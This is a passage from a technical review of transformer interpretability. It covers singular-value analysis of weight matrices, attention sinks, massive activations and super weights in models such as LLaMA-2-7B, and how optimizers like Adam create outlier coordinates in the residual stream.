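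Millidge and Black also tested whether the directions affect the output. From a late head, they subtracted one piece $\sigma_i u_i v_i^\top$ whose top tokens concerned fire. On a prompt that called for the word "fire", this lowered the word's probability much more than removing other directions from the same head did. Such edits rarely changed the model's overall behavior, probably because other layers do similar work.

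*Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (Miyashita, 2026) decomposed the output matrix itself. Each row of this matrix belongs to a token, so its left singular vectors already have one entry per token, and rotating the residual stream does not change them. In GPT-OSS-120B, the first direction favored punctuation and common words such as "and" and "the", much like the top directions in GPT-2. Later directions grouped terms from formal specifications or software engineering. The most coherent direction in Gemma-2-2B grouped English words in pre-nineteenth-century spelling, with the long s, which suggests the training data contained many digitized old books.

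*From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the approach beyond language models, to CLIP, a model that relates images to text. The paper decomposes CLIP's value-output matrices and treats one set of singular vectors as the directions a head reads and the other as the directions it writes.

All these interpretations depend on singular vectors. The singular values only set the order in which the directions appear. The directions are interpreted through the vocabulary, which has its own natural axes, one per token, that do not depend on how the residual stream is stored. The interpretations are exactly independent of the residual axes only if the analyst folds in the gains first. Millidge and Black left the normalization out of their calculation, and Miyashita decomposed the output matrix as stored, so two stored versions of the same model could give somewhat different word lists.

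### Directions inside heads and MLPs

A list of words does not show which directions a model needs for a particular task. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) looked for those directions in GPT-2 small. They decomposed the query-key and value-output products of every head and both matrices of every MLP, after adding the biases as an extra row or column. They then gave each singular direction a multiplier between 0 and 1. They trained the multipliers to keep the model's predictions close to the original while penalizing the sum of the multipliers, so that the multipliers for directions the task did not need would fall toward zero.

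When the task was to complete sentences in which one person gives something to another, about 9% of the directions were enough to reach an accuracy of 0.70, compared with 0.79 for the full model. For choosing between "he" and "she", about 3% of the directions gave 0.75, compared with 0.77. The result was worse for the third task, continuing a sentence with a larger number than one already mentioned, where about 5% of the directions gave an exact-match score of only 0.33.

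These percentages make the model look simpler than it is. For the value-output and MLP matrices, the procedure fed the rejected directions activations from an altered prompt with a different correct answer, rather than deleting them. The two prompts are otherwise similar, so the rejected directions could still carry much of the information needed to process a sentence of that kind. The result shows that a few directions carry most of the *difference* between the two prompts.

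The selected directions also reproduced the model's predictions much better than an equal number chosen by singular value. A large singular value means the matrix strongly amplifies a direction, but the effect on a task also depends on how often the input contains that direction and on what later layers do with the result.

Ahmad and colleagues examined one head that matters for the sentence-completion task. Its seventh direction separated names from verbs, with average activations of +3.5 and −4.4, and its 28th responded to names. Its first direction responded 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of the sequence than to later tokens. The first directions of some other heads also responded to the first token. Massive activations, which also occur mainly on the first token, would produce the same pattern.

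In *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers*, Xue and Andrzejak (2026) apply a similar approach to the MLPs of the GPT-2 family. They pair a singular vector that detects an input pattern with an "effector" vector that determines what the MLP writes in response, and they measure how much each pair contributes directly to a prediction. The method needs no training, and they report that it takes orders of magnitude less compute than methods that train a second network to find features. Its conclusions, like those of Ahmad and colleagues, depend on the vectors and on running the model.

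The main weakness of these methods has nothing to do with the residual axes. Singular vectors are perpendicular to each other by construction, but a model's features need not be. Take a matrix with two rows, $f_1^\top$ and $f_2^\top$, which detect two features. Let both vectors have length 1 and an angle of 60 degrees between them. Then

$$WW^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

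and the singular values are √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and √0.5 ≈ 0.71. The input directions are proportional to f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂, so neither is one of the features. A word list for the first would mix the two meanings. A matrix also has no more singular directions than its rank, which for a head of GPT-2 small is about 64, so the SVD cannot list every feature if the model packs in more than that.

### Learning at both ends of the spectrum

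Staats and colleagues make the best case for the singular values themselves. In BERT-base, Pythia-410M and Llama-3.1-8B, they compared each spectrum with the Marchenko–Pastur law, compared the singular vectors with the activations, and then deleted parts of the spectrum to see what the models lost.

The spectra departed from the law at both ends. In a square matrix, the bulk reaches down to zero, so no singular value can fall below it. But BERT's MLP matrices are 3,072 by 768, so their bulk runs from 0.5 to 1.5 times *s*√3072. A singular value well below the lower edge belongs to a direction that training has weakened relative to the others. Staats and colleagues found such values in several MLP matrices, and large outliers in the query, key and value matrices. The attention-output matrices mostly stayed close to the law's prediction for random matrices.

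The singular vectors at both ends of the spectrum also overlapped with the main directions of variation in the activations (the eigenvectors of their covariance matrix). In one BERT matrix, the overlap exceeded 0.5 outside the bulk, compared with about 0.12 for a random vector. In Pythia, the overlap was absent before training and had appeared in every type of matrix after 1,000 updates, but for the smallest singular values of the MLP matrices it emerged only late in training.

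For the deletion test, Staats and colleagues split the singular values of each Pythia matrix into ten equal groups by size, set one group to zero in all matrices of a given type, and measured the increase in perplexity. As expected, deleting the largest tenth always did great damage, since it changes the matrix most. But in the MLP matrices, deleting the smallest tenth did more harm than deleting groups from the middle of the spectrum, although it changed the weights less. When they fine-tuned BERT to answer yes-or-no questions, removing the smallest values before fine-tuning hardly affected the final accuracy, but removing them afterwards reduced it sharply. In the version published at NeurIPS 2025, they report that the smallest tenth can be the third most influential of the ten after fine-tuning.

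All three steps would give the same result in a rotated copy of the model with folded gains. The first uses only singular values, and the other two show that it often identifies the right places, so the spectrum is a useful first check for where a matrix has learned something. Finding out what it has learned also required the singular vectors and the activations. A high overlap between the two could also come from an outlier coordinate that dominates both.

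### Conclusions from singular values alone

Some studies draw conclusions from the spectrum without this second step. Miyashita compares the two largest singular values of each output matrix. Their ratio is 1.9 in GPT-OSS-120B, 3.8 in Gemma-2-2B and 5.9 in Qwen2.5-1.5B. Miyashita infers different "design philosophies" from these ratios and the way the later values decline, and suggests that Gemma's output should be easier to control.

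The ratio cannot support such a strong conclusion, because it can change while the model's predictions stay the same. Adding the same vector *c* to every row of the output matrix changes every token's score by the same amount, *c*·*h*, where *h* is the final normalized vector, so the probabilities after the softmax do not change. The added matrix has rank one and singular value √*N*·‖*c*‖, where *N* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. For GPT-OSS-120B, which has 201,088 tokens, a vector of length 0.1 gives a singular value of about 45, roughly twice the largest that Miyashita reports for that model. In a model that does not reuse its output matrix as the embedding, one could therefore give the ratio almost any value without affecting the predictions. Subtracting the average row before computing the SVD would remove the effect of any such shared vector.

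*Spectral taxonomy of QK circuits in transformer models* sorts attention heads by the spectrum of the query-key product $W_Q^\top W_K$, so that if one head turns out to be unimportant, researchers can guess which others are. The product is a better object to analyze than the separate query and key matrices. Without rotary encoding, one can multiply $W_Q$ by any invertible matrix $A$ and $W_K$ by the inverse transpose of $A$ without changing which tokens attend to which. This can change the singular values of the separate matrices, but not the product or its spectrum.

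The argument from invariance therefore requires more than invariance to rotation. A statistic that describes only the function must stay the same under every change that preserves the function, including rescaling neurons and shifting the output matrix. The singular values of a single stored matrix often change under such operations.

### Do separately trained models share their axes?

If the axes are arbitrary, separately trained models should end up with unrelated ones. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, tested this on nine Pythia-70m models that have different random seeds and a residual stream of width 512. McCann ran pairs of models on the same text and used a Procrustes fit to find the orthogonal matrix *R* that best maps one model's activations onto the other's. Fitting eight pairs at seven places in the network gave 56 such matrices.

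They looked like uniformly random rotations. For any orthogonal *R*,

$$\|R - I\|_F^2 = 2d - 2\,\mathrm{tr}\,R$$

The trace of a random rotation averages zero, so the expected distance from the identity is √1024 = 32.00. The average distance for the 56 matrices was 31.99. Their eigenvalues were statistically indistinguishable from those of simulated random rotations.

McCann then used sparse autoencoders, small networks that express an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. In most layers, an autoencoder trained on one model reconstructed another model's activations worse than a constant guess. After rotation by *R*, the autoencoder recovered 85–99% of their variance.

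These tests are weaker than they look, because neither can distinguish a random rotation from the matrix that shifts every coordinate one place along and moves the last to the front. That matrix mixes no coordinates, yet its distance from the identity is exactly 32, and its eigenvalues are spread evenly around the unit circle, almost like those of a random rotation.

The reconstruction test has a similar problem. In a smaller model that McCann also studied, Gaussian noise with the same mean and covariance as the activations scored 94–98%, so a high score mainly shows that *R* has aligned the directions of large variance. After rotation, the average correlation between an individual feature's activity in two Pythia models was only 0.25 to 0.44, depending on the layer, so the models are at best roughly rotated copies of each other.

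Another of McCann's results is hard to reconcile with random rotations. Before any rotation, the dictionary directions from two Pythia models matched closely in the middle layers, with an average best cosine similarity of 0.91 to 0.93. Among 4,096 unrelated directions in 512 dimensions, the best match would be about 0.16. McCann explains this by saying that the dictionaries agree but the parts of the autoencoders that read the activations do not. However, each dictionary has to reproduce activations in its model's own axes, so it should rotate with them. Perhaps the autoencoders started from the same random weights and many dictionary directions barely moved during training. The broader conclusion does not depend on this study alone. Oskin also found that corresponding directions in separately trained models were about 90 degrees apart.

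Each of the nine models could still have a few special coordinates, because the two main tests would hardly detect them. If the special coordinates of two models responded to the same tokens, *R* would have to map one axis onto the other, whereas a strictly uniform random *R* would spread a special coordinate of one model over all 512 coordinates of the other. Suppose *R* maps *k* coordinates one to one and mixes the rest at random. If these coordinates have the same positions in both models, the expected distance from the identity falls to about √(2(512 − *k*)), which is 31.97 for one coordinate and 31.84 for five. The middle 80% of McCann's values run from 31.94 to 32.03, so one shared position could go unnoticed, while five should be detectable. If the positions differ between models, as one would expect with different random seeds, the expected distance stays at 32.

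McCann also measured the distance to the nearest permutation matrix, which is more sensitive to this, and got 29.6. McCann attributes the drop from 32 to the search over many permutations, which explains most of the drop but perhaps not all of it. A distance of 29.6 means that the 512 entries of *R* selected by the permutation add up to about 74. In a random rotation of this size, the largest entry of a row averages about 0.134, so the sum could not exceed about 69, and the distance could not fall much below 29.8. The gap would be explained if a few coordinates carried over one to one, but the result is only a hint of this, because a search that allowed sign flips would lower the limit to about 29.6 and also explain the gap.

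McCann's result is therefore compatible with a few special coordinates in each model. The largest entries of *R* would settle the question, because a coordinate carried over intact would give an entry close to 1 or −1, while the largest entry in a random rotation of this size is about 0.2.

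## The case for looking at individual coordinates

Some of the computations that trained language models depend on pass through a few fixed coordinates of the residual stream. In LLaMA-2-7B, one such computation runs from the first token of a text, through a single MLP neuron and coordinate 2533, to the attention heads that read the result. The singular values of the matrices along this path do not identify the neuron or the coordinate. Researchers who study outliers therefore argue that a description without coordinates omits part of the mechanism.

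### From the first token to an attention sink

In many attention heads, most tokens give a large share of their attention to the first token, even when it carries little information. Researchers call such a token an attention sink. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that in LLaMA and similar models the first token often receives the most attention in 98% of heads. A common explanation is that a head's attention weights must add up to 1, so the attention has to go somewhere even if no token is relevant.

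*The Structural Origin of Attention Sink* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) traces how LLaMA-2-7B produces its attention sink. The chain starts with the rule that a token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so each head passes on the first token's value vector unchanged. For later tokens, a head averages several value vectors, and an equal average of *n* independent vectors has 1/*n* of the variance of a single vector. When Li and colleagues fed the model random tokens, the variance after this averaging in the second layer was highest at the first position and fell sharply after it.

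The MLP of the same layer turns this difference into an extreme value. In a Llama-style MLP, a hidden neuron outputs SiLU(*g*·*x*)(*u*·*x*), where *x* is the token's normalized vector and *g* and *u* are the neuron's rows in the gate and up matrices. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and maps large negative ones to nearly zero. In neuron 7890, *g* and *u* are unusually long. The first token's normalized vector aligns with *g* and has a large dot product with *u*, while later tokens barely activate the neuron.

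Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, explain why the response is so extreme. For the tokens concerned, SiLU changes its input very little, and *g* and *u* are almost parallel. If both point along a unit vector *s*, then

$$\mathrm{SiLU}(g\cdot x)\,(u\cdot x) \approx \|g\|\,\|u\|\,(s\cdot x)^2 = \|g\|\,\|u\|\,d\cos^2\theta$$

where θ is the angle between *x* and *s*, and the normalized vector *x* has length √*d* after folding. Doubling the cosine quadruples the output, so a token that is well aligned with *s* stands out far more than its alignment alone would suggest. Because the first token attends only to itself, the attention block applies the same linear map to it in every text, and this map turns almost any token toward *s*. Of the 32,000 tokens in LLaMA-2-7B's vocabulary, 31,887 produced a massive activation when Sun and colleagues put them first.

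The neuron's output reaches the residual stream through column 7890 of the down-projection, which holds one weight for each residual coordinate. Most of these weights are close to zero, but a few are large, including the one for coordinate 2533. Multiplying the neuron's large output by this weight produces the massive activation. Since later blocks only add to the stream, the value persists until the MLP of the second-to-last layer adds a value of similar size and opposite sign.

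Normalization makes the first token's vector nearly the same in every text. If the value λ at coordinate *c* dominates the vector, the root mean square is about |λ|/√*d*, and

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) \approx \mathrm{sgn}(\lambda)\,\sqrt{d}\,\gamma_c\, e_c$$

The size of λ and nearly everything specific to the token cancel. In the third layer, Li and colleagues measured a magnitude of 1.2568 at coordinate 2533 after normalization and a mean magnitude of 0.0048 elsewhere, a ratio of about 263. Without a gain, no coordinate of the normalized vector can exceed √4096 = 64, so the gain on coordinate 2533 must be at least 1.2568/64, or about 0.02. The coordinate still dominates the vector after such a strong reduction.

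Multiplying this vector by a head's key matrix gives roughly 1.2568 times column 2533 of the matrix. (Li and colleagues call it a row because they write vectors as rows.) The other 4,095 coordinates also contribute. If their values are roughly Gaussian, their combined length is 0.38. If the columns of the key matrix also have similar norms and unrelated directions, the cosine between the key and column 2533 is about 0.96.

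A head attends to the first token if its queries point toward this key. Li and colleagues compared the key with the top singular direction of each head's query matrix. In heads where the two were closely aligned, almost every query had a positive dot product with the key. In the same layer, An and colleagues found that the queries and keys of tokens with massive activations line up in two dimensions, and that these tokens have small value vectors, so the sink absorbs attention but adds little to the head's output.

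Li and colleagues tested the start of the chain by intervening in the model. When they prevented a token in the middle of a text from attending to earlier tokens, it became a new attention sink. They could also create a sink by moving a token's attention output further from the average. Multiplying the whole output by a single factor did not create one, so a long vector alone is not enough. They then trained models with 152 million parameters and normalized the output of each attention head. Averaged over layers and four random seeds, the ratio of the first token's largest coordinate to its mean magnitude fell from 83 to 34, and the validation loss fell from 2.781 to 2.742.

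Standard pre-norm models usually create attention sinks through massive activations, but a model can create a sink without them. Sun and colleagues trained 7-billion-parameter models from scratch, some with an extra normalization of each block's output. The extra normalization reduced the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but their measure of attention sinks fell only from 46.0% to 44.7%. Perplexity improved slightly, from 10.1 to 9.8.

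### Super weights

An and colleagues found LLaMA-2-7B's weight outliers in the down-projections of the second layer and the last two layers. Each weight outlier shared its coordinate with an activation outlier.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, showed how much can depend on just one of these weights. They found it by looking for a spike in both the input and the output of a down-projection. If neuron *k* has an extreme value and the output has one at coordinate *j*, the neuron's value times the weight *W*_jk probably accounts for most of the output at *j*. In LLaMA-2-7B, they found the weight at row 2533 and column 7890 in the second layer, the coordinate and neuron that Li and colleagues later studied.

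For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues used the older Llama-7B:

| Change to Llama-7B | Average accuracy | Perplexity on WikiText-2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.7 |
| Super weight set to zero | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| 7,000 other largest weights set to zero | 69.2% | 6.1 |
| Super weight set to zero, massive activation restored | 50.1% | 721 |

Without the super weight, the model put much more probability on tokens such as "the" and the comma. The massive activation shrank by 75%, but restoring it recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy. So the weight must also matter in some other way, perhaps through its smaller effect on the same coordinate of other tokens.

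Later work confirmed the effect but found limits. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that removing the weights at the coordinates Yu and colleagues listed for five models raised perplexity enormously in all five. In five other models, removing the two largest down-projection weights had no measurable effect. A large weight matters only if its input is also large. Qin et al. (2026), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, report that masking 3 to 10 neurons can destroy a model's language ability, and that these neurons are almost all in down-projections.

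The locations of the super weights are further evidence for fixed coordinates. In this table, rows stand for residual coordinates and columns for MLP neurons:

| Model | Shape of down-projection | Rows with super weights | Columns with super weights | Perplexity before and after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 × 8,192 | 1764 | 1710, 8041 | 13.1 → 47,951 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,096 × 11,008 | 269 | 453, 2300, 7467, 8275 | 9.6 → 42,024 |
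| Mistral-7B | 4,096 × 14,336 | 2070 | 7310 | 8.1 → infinite |
| Phi-3-mini | 3,072 × 8,192 | 525, 1113, 1693 | 808, 2723 | 9.5 → 3,543 |

The four super weights of OLMo-7B are in four different layers, yet all write to coordinate 269. If the coordinate in each layer were independently random, the chance of all four matching would be about 1 in 69 billion. The removal experiment used two of these four weights. In Phi-3-mini, two neurons in different layers write to the same three coordinates.

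Few numerical values of super weights are available. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* reports that the largest weights in OLMo-1B are 0.83. The super weights it tracked in this model during fine-tuning had a mean magnitude of 0.206, about 58 times that of their neighbors. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose down-projections have shape 1,536 × 8,960, the largest weights reach 1.20, but removing them did no harm. The positions of the super weights in OLMo-1B hardly depend on the text, since nine weights produced the largest activation spikes in all 1,000 passages tested.

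### Outliers as a means of rescaling

Massive activations affect only a few tokens, but other outlier coordinates are large on almost every token. *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* (Qiu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls these coordinates residual sinks and argues that a model uses them to control the size of all its other coordinates.

The arithmetic is simple. Suppose one coordinate has the value *a* and all the others have magnitude 1. RMSNorm, before its gain, divides every coordinate by

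$$\sqrt{\frac{a^2 + d - 1}{d}} \approx \sqrt{1 + \frac{a^2}{d}}$$

When *d* = 4,096, a value of *a* = 64 reduces the other coordinates to 0.71, and *a* = 400 reduces them to 0.16. A layer can therefore scale down the whole vector by writing to a single coordinate. The outlier stays large after the division, but a small gain can keep it from affecting the next matrix. Qiu and colleagues observed this pattern in a model with 24.6 billion parameters. Coordinate 304 was large on all tokens, and its gain fell as low as 0.004, while most gains stayed close to 1.

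To test the explanation, Qiu and colleagues trained models with 2 billion parameters and clipped the values in the residual stream. Training diverged with a limit of 100 or less, and a limit of 1,000 raised the final loss by 0.006. Clipping also interfered with massive activations, so they repeated the test with gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by a learned, input-dependent factor and so reduces the need for attention sinks. The model then trained even with a limit of 10, and its loss rose by only 0.003. Most of the instability therefore seems to come from disrupting attention, and less of it from disrupting residual sinks.

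In a more direct experiment, Qiu and colleagues moved the outlier's role from the activations into a parameter. Their method, PreAffine, adds a learned vector λ₁ with one multiplier per coordinate *before* the normalization:

$$\mathrm{PreAffineRMSNorm}(x) = \mathrm{RMSNorm}(\lambda_1 \odot x)$$

With PreAffine, a coordinate of moderate size in the residual stream can become large inside the normalization and shrink all the others. In the 2-billion-parameter model with gated attention, the largest activation fell from 2,800 to 640, and the loss improved by 0.003. In one PreAffine model, λ₁ reached 7.19 at coordinate 1326, where the ordinary gain was 0.06. The model still amplified one coordinate before the division and suppressed it afterwards, but part of the amplification came from a fixed parameter.

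Another variant multiplied the output of each normalization by an input-dependent gate, which gave the model a direct way to rescale. The largest activation fell further, to 430, and the loss was 0.006 lower than without the gate. This supports the idea that the outliers serve to rescale, since they shrank when the model had another way to rescale.

Whether models need this kind of rescaling is less clear. Qiu and colleagues replaced RMSNorm with Dynamic Tanh, which acts on each coordinate separately, so no coordinate can rescale the others, and the loss rose by 0.259. Sun and colleagues made a similar replacement in their 7-billion-parameter model, and perplexity fell from 10.1 to 10.0. The learning rate may explain the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but their Dynamic Tanh version converged only at 0.0005. Sun and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0003.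 Rescaling through outliers may mainly help models train at high learning rates.

### A rotated network would do the same work

One can object that none of these mechanisms needs a coordinate axis. The computational invariance theorem implies that one can fold LLaMA-2-7B's normalization gains into the adjacent weight matrices and then rotate its residual stream by a random orthogonal matrix $Q$ without changing its predictions. If the super weight has the value $w$, the rotation changes its contribution to neuron 7890's output from $we_{2533}$ to $wQe_{2533}$. The rotated key matrix $W_KQ^\top$ maps $Qe_{2533}$ to the same key that $W_K$ produced from $e_{2533}$. But the largest of the 4,096 entries of $Qe_{2533}$ would typically be only about five times their mean magnitude, so no coordinate stands out any more.

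This reply is right that the computation needs a particular direction, which need not be a coordinate axis. But in the rotated copy, the single weight *w* from the super-weight experiment becomes 4,096 small contributions of typical size *w*/64, spread over column 7890. Setting any one of these entries to zero would hardly matter. Doing the same damage would require subtracting the whole piece $w\,(Qe_{2533})\,e_{7890}^\top$, which changes the entire column. The model therefore depends on this piece of the matrix in either basis, but whether changing a single number can destroy the model depends on how its weights are stored.

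*The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos, 2026) provides evidence for the same view. Three Pythia-410m models with different random seeds had no coordinate in common among their three largest at the sink token, so neither the architecture nor the data determines which coordinates become large. In a smaller model, the paper measured the gradient at this token while removing the large coordinates one at a time. The gradient was inversely proportional to the root mean square of the whole vector, a quantity that no rotation can change. Removing the massive activation changed this root mean square by only about 5%.

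A model can also replace a super weight with something less localized. *Superweight Surgery* describes an attempt to repair OLMo-1B after setting its super weight, at row 1764 and column 1710, to zero. Training a small local patch produced a new, distributed circuit rather than simply restoring the old one.

However, some coordinates in the circuit are still not arbitrary. Rotating the residual stream does not mix hidden neurons, so neuron 7890 remains the same neuron. The reply also does not apply to a PreAffine model with unequal multipliers, because rotating the stream generally changes the root mean square of λ₁ ⊙ *x*, and folding cannot remove λ₁, which is applied before the division. Using λ₁ in place of the outlier therefore makes the stored axes part of the architecture.

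Even in an ordinary transformer, a complete description has to include the special direction, because the second layer writes along it, later layers' key matrices read it, and a late layer cancels it.

The stored axes also matter when a model's numbers are rounded. Yu and colleagues stored the weights and activations of OLMo-7B in eight bits, which raised its perplexity from 7.51 to 8.70. Keeping only the massive activation at higher precision lowered it to 7.80. Rounding acts on each stored number separately, which is why QuaRot rotates a model before rounding it.

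Finally, the reply does not explain why training put the special direction so close to an axis.

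## Whether the preferred coordinates belong to the computation or to the training

Training put LLaMA-2-7B's special direction almost exactly on an axis, although the model could form its attention sink with that direction spread over all 4,096 coordinates. Transformers may learn or run better when large features occupy single coordinates, which would make the axes part of the computation. Alternatively, the training procedure may favor the stored axes even though the model gains nothing from them. In that case, an analysis could ignore the axes without losing anything about the function, although the singular values alone would still omit the singular vectors. Researchers have tested these explanations by changing the axes, the optimizer and the normalization during training.

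### Rotations during training

In 2023, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic ran a 200-million-parameter model on 128 sequences of 1,024 tokens and called a coordinate an outlier if its value ever exceeded 6 in magnitude. A typical layer had 20 to 60 outliers among its 1,280 coordinates. The kurtosis of the activations was far above 3, the value expected without special axes, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when they randomly rotated the same activations.

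LayerNorm seemed the most likely cause of the preferred coordinates, because its gains act on each coordinate separately. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with an RMSNorm that has one shared gain and so does not depend on the axes. The new model performed as well as the original, but its activations were at least as heavy-tailed.

Neel Nanda and Alex Silverstein suggested another cause, the limited precision of computer arithmetic. Adding a small number to a large one loses digits, so a model might benefit from keeping large features in their own coordinates. But rotating a trained model barely changed its loss, which rules this out for the forward computation. Precision could still matter for the gradients, so Elhage and colleagues also built rotations into training. In one model, every block read *Rx* instead of *x* and multiplied its output by $R^\top$ before adding it to the stream.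 All blocks shared the same fixed random rotation *R*. In another model, every read and every write had its own random rotation. Both models trained essentially as well as the original.

| Model | Kurtosis in the residual stream | Kurtosis at the MLP input |
|---|---|---|
| No rotation | far above 3 | far above 3 |
| One shared rotation | about 3 | far above 3 |
| Independent rotations | about 3 | slightly above 3, mostly in early layers |

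With one shared rotation, the outliers moved to the axes in which the blocks store their weights. With independent rotations, a coordinate of one weight matrix corresponds to a random mixture of coordinates in the next, so the layers cannot all enlarge the same coordinate. The model trained this way had almost no aligned outliers anywhere and still reached the same loss, which is good evidence that transformers do not need them.

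Elhage and colleagues tentatively attributed the privileged basis to the Adam optimizer, the strongest remaining influence that depends on the stored axes. They did not train a model with a different optimizer.

### Why Adam's step depends on the axes

Let *W* be a reading matrix and *G* the gradient of the loss with respect to it. Rotating the residual stream by *Q* turns *W* into $WQ^\top$ and *G* into $GQ^\top$. A step of stochastic gradient descent (SGD) with learning rate η then gives

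$$WQ^\top - \eta\,GQ^\top = (W - \eta G)\,Q^\top$$

The result is the rotated version of the ordinary step, so two models that start as rotated copies of each other remain rotated copies throughout training.

Adam keeps a running average *m* of each weight's gradient and a running average *v* of its square, and changes the weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a small constant. Rotating a vector and then squaring its entries gives a different result from squaring first and rotating afterwards, so the rotated copies drift apart.

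Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, proves that every rule of this kind has the same problem. Suppose an optimizer applies a fixed function φ to each entry of the gradient. Rotating the gradient row (*a*, 0) by an angle θ gives a first entry of *a* cos θ, so if the rule has no preferred axes,

$$\varphi(a\cos\theta) = \varphi(a)\cos\theta - \varphi(0)\sin\theta$$

A rotation by 180 degrees gives φ(−*a*) = −φ(*a*), so φ(0) = 0. The equation then reduces to φ(*a* cos θ) = φ(*a*) cos θ for all *a* and θ. Therefore φ(*t*)/*t* is the same for every nonzero *t*, and φ only multiplies the gradient by a constant, as SGD does.

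More generally, Singh shows that a rule based only on the current gradient $G$ respects these rotations exactly when it has the form $H(GG^\top)\,G$ for some matrix-valued function *H*. Muon, which makes the gradient's singular values equal, has this form. A version of Adam with one adaptive learning rate shared by all weights also respects rotations. The axis dependence therefore comes from scaling each weight separately, not from adapting the learning rate.

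The choice of axes can also affect which function a model learns. Singh trained pairs of transformers that computed the same function at the start but stored each head's queries and keys in rotated axes. Under Adam, the two models diverged at the first step about 10,000 times as much as a pair that differed only by a tiny random perturbation. By the end of training, their query-key products differed by 56% in relative Frobenius distance. These products do not depend on the axes inside a head, so the models had learned different functions.

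This still does not explain why Adam produces a few very large coordinates. On its first step, Adam changes almost every weight by the same amount, which would not favor any one coordinate. He et al. split the change in kurtosis into terms with different powers of the learning rate and found that higher-order terms accounted for most of the increase. Lower learning rates accordingly produced smaller outliers, as did a larger ε, which makes Adam's steps less adaptive.

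### Adam against other optimizers

In a 12-million-parameter model trained on simple children's stories, excess kurtosis rose above 100 with Adam but stayed near 0 with SGD and momentum. SGD needed about 16 times as many steps to reach the same loss, so repeating the comparison on larger models would take a lot of compute.

In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2025) introduced OrthoAdam, an optimizer that keeps Adam's speed. It multiplies the gradient by a fixed random orthogonal matrix, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated axes, and rotates the step back. They compared it with other optimizers on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. These models had a single gain per normalization and a modified softmax that lets a head's attention weights sum to less than 1.

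| Optimizer | Kurtosis | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 140.0 | 26.6 |
| RMSProp | 70.5 | 27.4 |
| SGD with momentum (8 times as long) | 5.0 | 25.3 |
| SGD without momentum (8 times as long) | 3.2 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | 3.0 | 26.8 |

RMSProp scales each weight's update separately, like Adam, but has no momentum, so the scaling alone is enough to produce outliers. OrthoAdam is the most informative case because it removed the outliers while keeping Adam's way of adapting step sizes and nearly the same perplexity.

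He and colleagues reached a similar result with SOAP, an optimizer that runs Adam in rotated axes computed from the gradients. In a 125-million-parameter model with standard LayerNorm, replacing AdamW (Adam with a modified weight decay) with SOAP reduced their kurtosis measure from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80. A value of 5.1 on their measure still means that some coordinates were larger than others.

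### Causes other than Adam

Adam's separate scaling of each weight can produce outlier coordinates, but it is not the only cause. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, trained six versions of a 1.4-billion-parameter model on 100 billion tokens each. Most of their Muon runs kept Adam for the embeddings, as is common. Some runs replaced the per-coordinate gains with a single gain per normalization. Some also added an embedding projection, a learned matrix placed after the embedding and before the output matrix.

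| Hidden matrices | Embeddings | Single gain | Embedding projection | Excess kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Adam | no | no | 1,818.56 |
| Muon | Adam | no | no | 1,575.12 |
| Muon | Muon | no | no | 361.35 |
| Muon | Adam | no | yes | 703.23 |
| Muon | Adam | yes | no | 66.69 |
| Muon | Adam | yes | yes | 0.04 |

Switching only the hidden matrices from Adam to Muon made little difference. Removing Adam from the embeddings as well still left an excess kurtosis of 361, so Adam cannot be the sole cause. The per-coordinate gains are the most likely source of the remaining kurtosis, since they act on each coordinate separately regardless of the optimizer.

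A symmetry argument predicts the result in the last row. Suppose the initial weights have no preferred axes, and neither the normalization nor any update to the stream's weights depends on the axes. Training is then as likely to produce any rotated version of the model as the original, so each activation vector is equally likely to point in any direction, and its excess kurtosis should be close to zero. The last run still used Adam for the embeddings, but the projection separated the embeddings' axes from the stream's. In each of the other five runs, the gains or Adam's scaling could act directly on the stream's axes.

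No run in the experiment combined a single gain with Muon for all matrices. The symmetry argument predicts that this combination would also give an excess kurtosis near zero, even without the projection.

When Kaul and colleagues restored per-coordinate gains to the model trained with OrthoAdam, its kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 381. Elhage and colleagues found outliers in a model trained with Adam and a single gain, so replacing Adam or removing the per-coordinate gains is not enough on its own to prevent outliers.

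Another of Kaul and colleagues' results is harder to explain. They combined both optimizers with the ordinary and the modified softmax in a 130-million-parameter GPT-2 and measured the first token separately:

| Optimizer | Softmax | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | ordinary | 515 | 142 |
| Adam | modified | 175 | 144 |
| OrthoAdam | ordinary | 446 | 20 |
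| OrthoAdam | modified | 10 | 7 |

With the ordinary softmax, OrthoAdam removed most of the outliers on later tokens but left the first token's massive activation aligned with the axes. In a Llama-style model of the same size, also with the ordinary softmax, switching to OrthoAdam had almost no effect even on later tokens (170.0 with Adam, 169.5 with OrthoAdam).

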